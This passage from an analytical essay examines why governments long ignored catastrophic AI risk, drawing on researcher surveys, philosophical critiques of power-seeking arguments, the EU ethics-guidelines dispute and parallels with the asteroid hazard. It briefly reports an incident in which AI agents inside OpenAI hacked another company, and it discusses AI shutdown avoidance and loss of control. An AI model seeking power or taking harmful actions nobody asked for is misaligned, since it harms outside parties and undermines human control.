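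Richards and colleagues make a related objection, comparing the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The table avoids this problem by using finite losses, but people can still choose inputs that give the answer they want. When the inputs are this uncertain, it usually makes sense to spend a little on learning more before spending a lot on a remedy. This is a fair defence of what the council recommended, but not of doing nothing.

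### What AI researchers estimated

The closest thing officials had to a numerical estimate of the risk came from AI Impacts, a research group in California that surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Its 2016 survey received replies from 352 researchers, about a fifth of those invited. In 2022 the group contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent.

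Both surveys asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent in both years. Respondents disagreed widely. In 2022, 48 per cent of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it no chance.

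The 5 per cent applies only if such machines exist, and it covers the long run with no end date, so it is not the chance of a catastrophe in any period governments plan for.

The survey results also call for caution because about five in six of the people invited in 2022 did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could make the results less alarming. Results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent.

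The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. AI Impacts asked some of its 2022 respondents how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise, or might reflect people's common tendency to find more detailed stories more believable. Also, knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects on humanity.

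These criticisms are good reasons not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement, but they do not justify assuming that the risk is zero. The surveys show that by 2016 concern about extreme outcomes was fairly common among working AI researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the impression that the professional societies gave the White House.

Official attention does not seem to have followed researchers' estimates of the risk. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, AI Impacts asked a new and larger sample directly about extinction or disempowerment, and the median estimate was again 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording. Governments had gone from near-silence to a summit while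 the typical researcher's estimate stayed the same, although researchers now expected general AI sooner.

The median then doubled to 10 per cent in a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, just before official attention fell. The response rate was only 10 per cent, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading companies, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) noted. Officials could not have reacted to the result in 2025, because AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026.

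### Today's philosophical critics

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has shown the risk to be substantial. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a version of the argument for the risk which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it and may take it from humanity for good. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he argues that it does not follow that a system will pursue it, because the system may have other goals that conflict with doing so. It follows even less that the system will pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone. He points out that money would help him with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it.

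Thorstad also examines mathematical results that some researchers use to fill the gap. Roughly, these show that most ways of arranging the values an AI system might place on different outcomes favour keeping its options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. He replies that counting possible arrangements reveals little about a system that developers have trained towards particular ones. Similarly, most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make that person a criminal, but this does not mean the person nearly became one.

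This is a serious objection to confident predictions of doom, but a weaker one to the claim that the risk deserved a place on an agenda. Refuting an argument for a high probability does not show that the probability is low, and a government needs much weaker evidence to ask for a study than to ban something. Thorstad himself criticizes the level of concern that followed 2023, which he thinks needs a correspondingly strong argument.

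He also cites the good moral understanding that language models now show in conversation, but a later incident complicates this point. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This is very far from disempowering humanity, but it shows that capable systems may adopt harmful means that nobody asked for.

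Richards and colleagues rely more on physical obstacles. AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repairs, so a system that killed everyone would destroy itself unless robots had already taken over mining, shipping and manufacturing. That takeover would take a long time and give people many "natural checkpoints" at which to step in. Like Obama, they expect to see the danger coming. If they are right, waiting was sensible provided that somebody was watching the checkpoints, but no intergovernmental body was responsible for doing so before 2023.

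### How the explanation fits the four facts

The belief that the risk was speculative explains a low priority better than it explains near-total absence from intergovernmental agendas, which needs some further cause. The White House wanted research, milestones and regular reports. An intergovernmental body that reasoned the same way might have asked its staff for an occasional review of progress towards general AI. That would have cost very little, but none seems to have done so.

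The exceptions are easy to explain. Britain's 2021 strategy combined concern about non-aligned general AI with an assessment and consultations, much as the American council had advised five years earlier. The European Parliament's final resolution likewise treated superhuman AI as a long-term matter and moved on to the law of robots.

The explanation can also account for the risk reaching intergovernmental agendas in 2023. If ChatGPT convinced officials that general AI might be close, they no longer had that reason to wait. On this account, officials changed their minds about when general AI might arrive, since researchers' typical estimate of the danger had not changed.

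The claim that the risk was too speculative does much worse at explaining why official interest fell in 2025. AI systems kept improving that year, and little happened to make general AI look more distant or easier to control. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, while attention went mainly to AI's economic promise and risks. They regained the public's attention in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the hacking. By September, the Los Angeles Times reported, policymakers in Washington and California were rushing to impose new safeguards. Officials responding to evidence would have had reason to take up the risk again after these incidents, but if they had been judging it by how speculative it was, they would have had no reason to lose interest in the meantime.

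## Fear of ridicule among officials and diplomats

An official who thinks a risk is real may still keep quiet about it because of the giggle factor, the tendency of a subject to provoke ridicule. Fearing ridicule differs from judging a risk too speculative. An official who fears ridicule will sound more worried among friends than in a meeting, whereas one who finds extinction by AI far-fetched will probably say the same in both settings.

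The phrase comes from other subjects that sounded like film plots. Scientists who listened for radio signals from other civilisations and astronomers who wanted a search for dangerous asteroids both used it to describe how politicians reacted to them. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's proposed search for signals one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasting public money. NASA began observing in 1992, and Congress cancelled the programme a year later at the urging of Senator Richard Bryan, who joked that it had yet to find "a single little green fellow". The programme cost about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget.

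Any member of Congress who defended the search had few votes to gain and could expect to be mocked. But Bryan also wanted to cut spending, and some of his colleagues no doubt thought the search was a waste of money. Even where mockery is on record, it is hard to tell how much it affected the outcome.

### The European Commission's expert group

The best-documented argument over whether an official text on AI should mention catastrophic risk took place in Brussels. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society, and asked them to write ethics guidelines. Their work was advisory, but it had influence outside the EU. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, notes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that several members also sat on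 the OECD's expert group, which adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI" for its own principles.

Members of the AI risk community took part in the group that wrote the EU's AI ethics guidelines. *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, names the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn as one of the group's 52 members and credits two colleagues with advising it.

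AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, included a sub-section on "potential longer-term concerns" straight after one on autonomous weapons. It gave three examples: conscious AI, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that such a system could build more powerful successors and "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The draft conceded that the probability of harm might be very low, but argued that the harm could be very high and called for spending to reduce the uncertainty. It also acknowledged that the passage was "highly controversial" within the group and asked for comments.

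More than 500 people commented on the draft as a whole, and Smuha writes that they contradicted one another most blatantly on general AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, complained about the draft's negative tone, which it thought might put students off careers in AI. It warned the group not to encourage "alarmists to delay progress". The group's members argued about general AI until the last hour of their March 2019 meeting, the last before adoption.

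The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), came out on 8 April. The long-term passage was much weaker.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the main text | Conscious AI, artificial moral agents, self-improving general AI | None |
| How control might fail | A footnote on self-improvement and lost alignment | No explanation |
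| Advice | Keep the concerns in view and spend money on reducing uncertainty | Keep the concerns in view and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement | The group admits it and asks for comments | A footnote names general AI and superintelligence, and adds that many people think such concerns unrealistic |

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch published in English, gives the most dramatic account of what happened in between. It reports that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta had interviewed members of the group, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had argued for the passage, but they do not say who told them about the threat, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They also overstate the cut by writing that only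 a footnote remained, when a short paragraph survived too. Their version of the footnote differs from the official one, perhaps because it was translated into German and back. The threat is plausible, given how late and how hard the members argued, but this article is the only source for it.

If Floridi did threaten to leave, he had reasons unrelated to embarrassment. In a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, he had called true AI "utterly implausible" and fear of it a distraction from real problems. He was also the lead author of the ethical framework from which the draft took its principle of "explicability", so he had a stake in the rest of the draft. In her work, Dignum treats AI systems as artefacts for which people remain responsible, so she may well have disliked a passage about machines becoming moral agents. Neither seems to have published an explanation of what happened in the group.

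Substantive objections and ridicule overlapped somewhat, though. In the same essay, Floridi nicknamed people who expected superintelligence the Church of Singularitarians. Members without a firm view might reasonably have wondered whether a passage on superintelligence would make the whole document look silly. Listing self-improving AI next to conscious machines probably added to this worry, because many people find machine consciousness harder to take seriously than loss of control, which does not require it.

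Metzinger blamed industry, which supplied 23 of the 52 members according to his slides on the European Parliament's website. The day after the guidelines were published, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted Metzinger's complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed" (Haggstrom 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Häggström had helped Metzinger with some late drafting that the group did not use. But Smuha writes that the members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, including general AI. She adds that most of them accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but that they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were among those risks.

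The Brussels episode is weaker evidence for the giggle factor than it first appears, because nobody involved kept quiet. One side published its worry, and the other objected openly enough to get most of it removed.

### How silence can hide concern

Fear of ridicule can explain why a topic stayed off agendas only if people were hiding what they thought. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Many people disliked communist rule but pretended otherwise, and each mistook the others' pretence for real support. Once a few had protested without disaster, more joined in, and governments that had looked secure fell within months. In a survey a few months later, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had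 taken them completely by surprise.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such chain reactions in a 1978 article about riots and other collective behaviour. His model also applies to meetings. Suppose ten delegations all worry about losing control of AI, but each will raise the issue only after a certain number of others have. That number is the delegation's threshold. The ten thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9.

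The delegation with a threshold of 0 raises the subject without waiting for any other. The delegation with a threshold of 1 then speaks, because one other has. The delegation with a threshold of 2 follows, and so on until all ten have raised the subject.

If the second threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first delegation still speaks, but nobody is willing to follow a single speaker. An observer would see ten worried delegations at the first meeting and one eccentric at the second, even though nine of the ten delegations have the same thresholds in both cases and the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

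Ridicule matters here because it deters delegations from speaking. Suppose that raising the subject causes a delegation 10 points of embarrassment if it goes first, and one point less for each delegation that has already spoken. A delegation that values speaking at 10 points will then go first, and one that values it at 8 will wait for two others. Now suppose an outside event reduces the embarrassment of going first to 9 points. Every delegation that was waiting now needs one fewer speaker ahead of it. At the second meeting, where only one delegation spoke, the two that were waiting for two others will now follow it, and the rest will follow in turn until all ten have spoken, even though none has become more worried about AI.

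The model shows that delegations could have been concerned without saying so, but not that any were. The same calculation applies to ten delegations that have no opinion about AI and simply like to say what others are saying. Diplomats also mostly speak on instructions. An official in the capital first has to propose the subject to a superior who may laugh, so it can be dropped at several stages before the meeting.

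### What consensus drafting adds

Most texts of the principles era needed consensus, so anyone determined to remove a sentence could do so. If each of 52 people independently has a 2 per cent chance of blocking a sentence, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving. If each has a 10 per cent chance of blocking it, that falls to about 0.4 per cent, even though some 47 of the 52 would typically have accepted the sentence. Real objections are not independent, since people listen to one another, but a small minority can still remove a sentence that a large majority would tolerate.

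This discourages people from speaking in the first place. Suppose the boldest of the ten delegations values getting a sentence into the text at 10 points and thinks it has an even chance of succeeding. Speaking is then worth about 5 points to it, which is too little to justify 10 points of embarrassment, so it stays silent along with the other nine.

The Brussels group's rules let members vote if they failed to reach consensus, so two threats to resign did not amount to a veto. But an ethics group that had just lost two well-known ethicists would have had trouble persuading anyone to adopt its guidelines.

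Consensus also hides disagreement afterwards. Every member of the group could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but Smuha reports that all of them signed and nobody wrote a dissent. Metzinger then complained in a newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and were a compromise he was not proud of. A count of formal dissents would miss his objection. Officials who cannot publish newspaper articles about their own negotiations would leave even less evidence of disagreement.

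### What officials have said

Very little direct testimony about this fear exists. No serving diplomat or official seems to have said before 2023 that they believed in the risk but kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

The closest evidence of hidden concern is that some officials told Nathan and Hyams they doubted the world was ready for a catastrophe. They may just as well have been people who had never thought much about AI catastrophe and were politely answering a direct question.

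Politicians' public remarks may also reflect a fear of ridicule. Comstock called loss of control far-fetched before saying it was worth discussing, and Johnson joked about terminators. People often use a disclaimer or a joke to protect themselves when they expect to be laughed at, but they also use both when they don't believe in the risk at all.

More politicians have spoken about catastrophic AI risk since 2023. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects statements by American politicians. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the politicians quoted insists that machines as clever as people are "very far from science fiction", apparently expecting some listeners to think otherwise.

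Former officials may find it easier to speak about catastrophic AI risk. In May 2025 an expert panel convened by the council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly published a report on general AI and urged the Assembly to act. dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares the council to the House of Lords, where former MPs often show more wisdom and objectivity than they did in the Commons. This is roughly what one would expect if officials had been hiding their concern while in office. But governments had held three summits on AI by 2025, so the subject was already being discussed openly, and the former presidents may have formed their views after they left office.

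Better evidence would have to date from before 2023. Strong support for the explanation would include private emails, diaries or rejected drafts in which officials raised the risk and colleagues warned them how it would sound, or an anonymous survey in which officials rated the risk much higher than they did on the record. If the archives hold only briefings on bias and jobs, with no mention of extinction, even to dismiss it, it is more likely that officials were not concerned. Interviews held now would be much weaker evidence, because people tend to believe they always had a worry once it becomes respectable.

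### Whether the story is self-serving

Fear of ridicule is a convenient explanation for people whose warnings governments ignored, because it lets them treat officials' silence as evidence that the officials secretly agreed but lacked the courage to say so. Anyone with an unpopular theory can offer the same explanation, even if the theory is unpopular because it is wrong.

Many critics of the risk also had arguments, which they still make now that the subject is respectable. In a September 2025 position paper, AlgorithmWatch said that it took the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously, but objected that superintelligence and general AI get far too much attention and that this undermines effective governance. Ridicule and argument are connected, because people laugh at what they find implausible. Some officials laughed in 2018 because they found the risk too speculative.

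The ridicule explanation would look more self-serving if the people warning about AI risk relied on it. Yudkowsky and Soares had more reason than most to blame ridicule, since their institute had been giving these warnings for two decades. Yet the page on If Anyone Builds It says the main obstacle was getting people to understand the threat. This also weakens the ridicule explanation, because two of the people best placed to have seen private concern among officials think most officials hadn't grasped the argument.

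Johnson's remark about terminators and the complaint about "alarmists" are both on the record, so the explanation does not depend on the accounts of people who were ignored. These remarks show that someone who raised catastrophic AI risk could expect a joke or an unflattering label, but not how many officials stayed silent for that reason.

### The four facts again

Fear of ridicule explains the near-total absence better than the belief that the risk was speculative does, because it can explain why no intergovernmental body seems to have asked for even an occasional review of progress towards general AI. Someone would have had to propose the review in front of colleagues, and the embarrassment could easily have outweighed the review's small benefit.

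The exceptions mostly occurred where the risk of embarrassment was low. Bostrom, Tegmark and Ord came to the UN as outsiders and spoke for themselves, and the British strategy used the dry phrase "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". The European Parliament fits this pattern less well. Delvaux, an elected politician, put her name to the passage on human survival, and her colleagues still passed the rest of her resolution, so it was evidently possible to raise the subject without being discredited.

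The threshold model is best at explaining the timing. The ridicule had hardly changed for years, so something else had to start the process, but the model shows how a modest push could have had a large and sudden effect. The extinction statement of May 2023 looks designed to give such a push, since people signed it together and nobody had to go first. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) listed the head of OpenAI, Microsoft's head of technology and the musician Grimes among the signatories of the 22-word statement. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted everyone to know how many others shared the concern.

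In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the statement, which the heads of AI companies had signed. Four years earlier, the Commission's own experts had moved general AI into a footnote. The same month, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), members of the new group praised the plan to study both good and bad futures as "quite unique" in international work on AI. Neither case proves that anyone had been hiding a worry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* attributes von der Leyen's words to technology companies steering officials away from the harm their products were already doing. Her use of the statement could reflect less embarrassment about the subject or simply deference to the company heads who signed it.

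Fear of ridicule is a poor explanation for the fall in attention in 2025. Once officials have heard one another say that a risk is real, they can't easily go back to thinking they are alone in believing it. General AI was also a serious topic that year. In May 2025 von der Leyen told a budget conference that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 but might now do so the following year. Yet governments had already moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit three months earlier, as Brookings noted with approval.

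Officials could work on the subject while the jokes continued. *‘You should freak out’* (2026), which The Irish Times published in March with a photograph of the Terminator's skull, reported that regulators in Brussels had brought in experts to watch for signs of companies losing control of their own AI.

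## How other speculative catastrophes reached the United Nations

A large asteroid impact is very unlikely in anyone's lifetime, and people once laughed at politicians who brought it up. Even so, governments agreed at the United Nations in 2013 on how to watch for impacts and plan against them. They have also considered a few other dangers that sounded like science fiction, with mixed results, and these cases help show what AI was missing.

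### Asteroids

Before 1989, hardly anyone outside a small group of scientists knew that an asteroid might threaten civilisation, according to Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). Chapman, an American astronomer, took part in many of the events he describes and wanted a bigger search for asteroids, so he is not a neutral witness.

The scientific case took shape in about 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues argued that an asteroid six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. The next year NASA held a workshop on the danger to people, but its chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had too much other work and never finished the report. Other scientists were not always receptive. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper on the danger by Chapman and David Morrison, and after an appeal allowed them only a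 poster.

Politicians took an interest after an asteroid passed fairly close to Earth in 1989. In September 1990 a committee of the US House of Representatives told NASA to do two studies, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on deflecting them. The committee reasoned that an impact was extremely unlikely but would have such large consequences that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". The European Commission's expert group used much the same argument about general AI in its 2018 draft.

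In early 1992, Morrison's committee on detection proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes that would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide within 25 years. The name came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which may have made the proposal harder to take seriously.

The deflection study attracted more ridicule. Its organisers kept the press out of a meeting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where the nuclear physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of missile defence discussed using bombs on asteroids. Journalists suspected the participants of looking for work after the Cold War. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Columnists also mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for a speech on the subject.

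NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. Chapman attributes this partly to the "giggle factor" and partly to the controversy over Teller, who wanted to practise on a real asteroid. The NASA official in charge also saw the search as competing with the basic research he preferred. Ridicule was therefore only one of several obstacles, even in a case famous for it.

In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left black spots as large as Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. According to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, the impacts provided "significant impetus that eventually led to" the agency's search programme. Congress asked for a new search plan before the week of impacts was over, but public fascination had faded by the time NASA delivered one in August 1995. NASA advised against paying for the plan, and Congress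 held no hearings. Congress returned to the subject in 1998, after a false alarm about an asteroid and just before the release of two Hollywood films about impacts.

| Year | Plan or commitment | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Spaceguard Survey, over 25 years | $50 million to build, about $10 million a year to run | NASA did not build it |
| 1993 | NASA money for searches | Under $500,000, down from a reported $1.5 million | NASA paid |
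| 1995 | Shoemaker's ten-year plan | About $60 million | NASA advised against it |
| 1998 | NASA's existing searches | $1.4–1.8 million a year | NASA promised roughly to double it |
| 2013 | UN warning network and planning group | Nothing from the UN's regular budget | States approved both |

International bodies took up the asteroid hazard while American officials were still arguing about money. The United Nations hosted a conference on it in New York. Chapman dates the conference to spring 1994, but it seems to have taken place in April 1995, after the Jupiter impacts. In March 1996 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged governments to support an inventory of asteroids more than half a kilometre wide. In 1999 a UN conference on outer space called for further work, which led in 2001 to an Action Team on Near-Earth Objects under the UN's space committee.

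The OECD, which later wrote the first intergovernmental standard on AI, was evidently also willing to discuss the collapse of civilisation. It commissioned *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003) for a workshop in January 2003. Chapman wrote that a three-kilometre asteroid could kill a billion people or more and begin "a new Dark Age".

The Action Team spent more than a decade reviewing existing work, looking for gaps and proposing better coordination. By the time of its final report, the United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012), astronomers had found about 90% of the estimated 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre.

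Astronomers could also calculate the odds of impact for each asteroid they found. A few nights of observations leave many possible orbits. Computers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory project thousands of these orbits about a century ahead, and the share that hit Earth gives a rough chance of impact. A centre in Pisa repeats the work by a different method. Later observations rule out more of the orbits, so the chance usually falls to zero. Astronomers at first gave the asteroid Apophis a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2029, but later ruled out that impact. In 2008 they spotted a three-metre object 20 hours before it reached the atmosphere over Sudan, and predicted its arrival to within two seconds.

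Estimates of the risk from undiscovered asteroids are based on how often impacts happen. Suppose an impact that kills a quarter of the world's population happens once in 500,000 years. Someone who lives for 75 years has a 75 in 500,000 chance of being alive for one, and then a one in four chance of dying in it, or about 1 in 27,000 overall. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* puts the risk at 1 in 40,000, between the risks of dying in a flood and in a tornado. This comparison lets officials who would feel foolish talking about the end of the world comfortably discuss asteroids as a risk slightly more likely to kill a person than a tornado.

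On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,200 people, as the space journalist Leonard David reported. The UN later agreed to the Action Team's proposals. The explosion may have made them easier to approve, but it cannot have inspired them, because the team had dated its final report 17 December 2012 and the UN subcommittee that was to consider it was already meeting in Vienna when the asteroid arrived.

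The subcommittee's working group adopted the recommendations on 22 February, a week after the explosion. The parent committee endorsed them in June and the General Assembly welcomed them in December. *One More U.N. Step Forward on NEOs* (Betts, 2013) reprints the text. The recommendations included an International Asteroid Warning Network, which would link institutions already tracking asteroids and recommend when to issue a warning, and a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies would work out how to deflect an asteroid. Slides dated three days after the explosion, from a space education centre in Mexico (CRECTEALC, 2013), include a third group, on disaster planning. The adopted text leaves that work to the warning network and allows other groups to be added later.

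States also agreed that none of this should cost the UN's regular budget anything. They dissolved the Action Team in February 2015 because it had finished its job, according to the UN Information Service (2015). The following year NASA formally took on planetary defence. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, links this to growing concern about impacts after Chelyabinsk. In January 2025 the warning network notified governments that an asteroid had a chance of just over 1 per cent of hitting Earth in 2032. Within a month, further observations had almost ruled out an impact.

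### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter reached the General Assembly much faster. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block sunlight and alter the climate. The next year a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted severe cooling over the northern continents and coined the name. In December 1984 the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Climatic effects of nuclear war* by 130 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. In it, the Assembly warned that even a limited nuclear war might leave "a darkened, frozen planet where conditions would be conducive to mass extinction".

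States voted for a text that included nuclear winter, a two-year-old hypothesis about a disaster nobody had seen. This is step four on the scale from side events to mandates. They asked the Secretary-General only to compile and distribute excerpts from existing studies. Canada and West Germany had put forward a separate draft, the United Nations' *Studies on nuclear winter hypotheses* (1984), so some states may have wanted more caution about the science.

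In 1985 the Assembly asked for a full study. A financial crisis at the United Nations delayed it by a year, and 11 experts began work in March 1987. They drew on an assessment that more than 300 scientists from 30 countries had helped prepare for an international federation of scientific bodies. Newer models suggested less cooling than the first ones, and the experts mostly avoided the term "nuclear winter" because most of the planet would not freeze. But they unanimously concluded in the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) that a major war carried a high risk of disrupting the global environment and could cause widespread starvation, even in countries that were not attacked.

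The United Nations did no comparable study for more than 35 years. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The United Nations says the panel has 21 members and should report in 2027.

France, Russia and Britain voted against the panel in committee, but 144 states voted for it and 30 abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*. France and Britain also reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The effort failed, with some NATO members voting in favour and others abstaining. Because the committee decides by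 majority, the three opponents could not block the panel, though any one of them could have done so under a consensus rule.

### Grey goo and geoengineering

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a disaster, nicknamed grey goo, in which microscopic machines that copy themselves escape and consume living things. British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about it, though he later denied having used the phrase. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. In July 2004 they advised that self-replicating machines were too remote to need regulation and that the safety of tiny manufactured particles deserved attention instead.

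Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had already argued that Drexler's machines could not work. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines. Two years later the OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials, which dealt with particle safety. Grey goo seems never to have been on an intergovernmental agenda, and so far this looks like the right decision.

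International bodies treated AI similarly during the principles era, addressing the nearer harms and leaving out the extreme one. But the people who had warned most prominently about AI did not withdraw their warnings.

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Critics fear that it could disrupt rainfall, or that temperatures would jump if the spraying suddenly stopped. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi to commission an assessment of the technologies and how to govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected. States also disagreed about how strongly to urge precaution, whether to cover carbon dioxide removal in the same study, and whether the UN's climate science panel should do the work instead. Switzerland withdrew the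 draft. In 2024 it also withdrew a second proposal, which was limited to reflecting sunlight.

### Which conditions mattered

The asteroid case suggests six conditions that may help get a danger onto the agenda. People had seen an impact, though on another planet. Astronomers agreed on how to calculate the odds. The first steps were cheap, and the UN already had a committee for outer space. Respected scientists vouched for the danger, and no powerful state or industry stood to lose much from a search.

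The entries in the table are judgements. "Partly" in the second row means scientists could model the effects of a disaster but not its likelihood. The step numbers in the last row run from a side event (1) to a mandate (5).

| Condition | Asteroids, 2013 | Nuclear winter, 1984 | Grey goo, 2004 | Geo-engineering, 2019 | AI, 2016 | AI, 2020 | AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed precedent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
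| Agreed way to calculate the odds | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cheap first step proposed to governments jointly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Body with a fitting mandate | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Respected scientific sponsors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| No powerful losers | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
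| Highest step reached | 5 | 4 | None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Hawking and Russell were respected sponsors of the issue in 2016, but the main professional societies told the White House that most researchers were sceptical. By 2023 the signatories of the extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Heads of leading AI companies had also signed, so those likely to lose from action on AI risk were at least divided. ChatGPT was evidence of what AI systems could do, but it was not a precedent for catastrophe, as the comet that hit Jupiter was.

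Governments held a summit about catastrophic AI risk in 2023, although, as in 2020, nobody had observed an AI catastrophe and there was no agreement on its probability. Nuclear winter also appeared in a UN resolution, although nobody could put a probability on nuclear war. An observed precedent and agreed odds probably help, but neither seems necessary. This weakens the argument that governments had to ignore AI because nobody could quantify the risk.

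Scientific sponsors and a proposal that required little of governments look more important. Asteroids, nuclear winter and AI in 2023 had both, while grey goo and AI before 2023 lacked at least one. Geoengineering had both and got a formal hearing, but its supporters could not get a text adopted over objections. These two conditions may therefore be enough to start a discussion, but agreement also depends on who objects and whether they can block it.

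However, a government usually makes a proposal because some of its officials are already interested, so the proposal may result from attention rather than cause it. The table also does not show why the scientists and the proposals arrived in 2023 rather than, say, 2019.

### Limits of the comparison

Four comparison cases are too few to show which of the six conditions matter, when six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. Asteroids meet all six because the list comes largely from the asteroid case. The choice of cases also depends on hindsight, since a danger that somebody mentioned once to a UN official and then dropped would have left little trace. Any entry marked "partly" could reasonably have been marked "yes" or "no".

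Asteroids are also an unusually easy danger to discuss. No company makes money from them, and looking for them does not make an impact more likely. AI is a product that companies and governments want, and they could lose a great deal if its development slowed. The closest parallel with asteroids was Sagan's worry that a "madman" could use a method for deflecting asteroids to steer one towards Earth. He wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all.

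The measures governments agreed on for asteroids were also modest. The equivalent for AI in 2018 would have been a network of existing research groups that sent a UN committee an annual report at no cost to the UN. This would have been easy to afford, but it would not have restrained anyone building AI systems.

### AI among the UN's disaster risks

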